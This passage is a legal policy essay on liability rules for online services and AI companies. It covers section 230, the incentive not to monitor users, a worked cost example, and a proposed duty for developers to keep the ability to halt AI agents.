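A duty that depends on knowing about a danger gives people a reason not to find out. This problem arose in American internet law in 1995, when a New York court decided *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. Someone had used a message board run by Prodigy, an online service, to accuse the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The court held that Prodigy could be liable for defamation as a publisher because it had content guidelines and used software and volunteers to enforce them. Four years earlier, a federal court had cleared CompuServe, a rival that did not review what appeared on its service. A company that wanted to avoid lawsuits was apparently better off not moderating its message boards.

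Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under section 230(c)(2), an online service is not liable for removing material in good faith because it considers the material objectionable. Another part of the section prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of what its users write. Together, these provisions removed the added liability a service could face for reviewing users' posts, but like most Good Samaritan statutes, they did not require anyone to act. A service that never moderates its message boards usually has the same protection against defamation claims as one that moderates them carefully.

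AI companies could face the same incentive as Prodigy to monitor less. OpenAI has to answer for ignoring a warning before Tumbler Ridge partly because it used software to detect such warnings.

To see how the law could make ignorance profitable, suppose that a company's users would injure ten people a year and that each injury leads to $1 million in damages. Monitoring would cost $2 million a year, reveal nine of the dangers, and let the company prevent six of the injuries.

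| The company pays for | Cost without monitoring | Cost with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers it knew about | $0 | $5 million |
| Dangers it knew or should have known about | $9 million | $5 million |
| Every injury | $10 million | $6 million |

Under the first rule, the company saves $5 million by not looking, and six more people get hurt. The second rule effectively includes a duty to monitor and makes looking cheaper than not looking. The third rule, under which the company pays whether or not it was careless, also makes looking cheaper. This is a good reply to people who oppose all duties to act on the grounds that companies will avoid learning anything. Their objection works against a duty triggered only by actual knowledge, but a legislature can choose a different trigger.

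Tying liability to control over a product could also discourage developers from keeping that control. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a missing update counts against a manufacturer only if it could have supplied one, so a developer could reduce its liability by selling software it can't update.

The remedy is to require companies to keep the ability to intervene, and Perez proposes this for every point at which someone could halt an AI agent. He notes that Congress imposed a similar requirement in 1893, when it made interstate railroads fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed. An inspector can check for brakes before a train leaves the station and could test a shutdown system in the same way, but a failure to use either one is usually discovered after someone is hurt.

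These duties also have drawbacks. A duty to monitor leads companies to read more private conversations, and a hacker can misuse a remote shutdown system. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download and run, and can't recall the copies afterward. A strict duty to retain control would prohibit this. A legislature that wants to allow it would have to write an exception and accept that nobody could switch off every copy.
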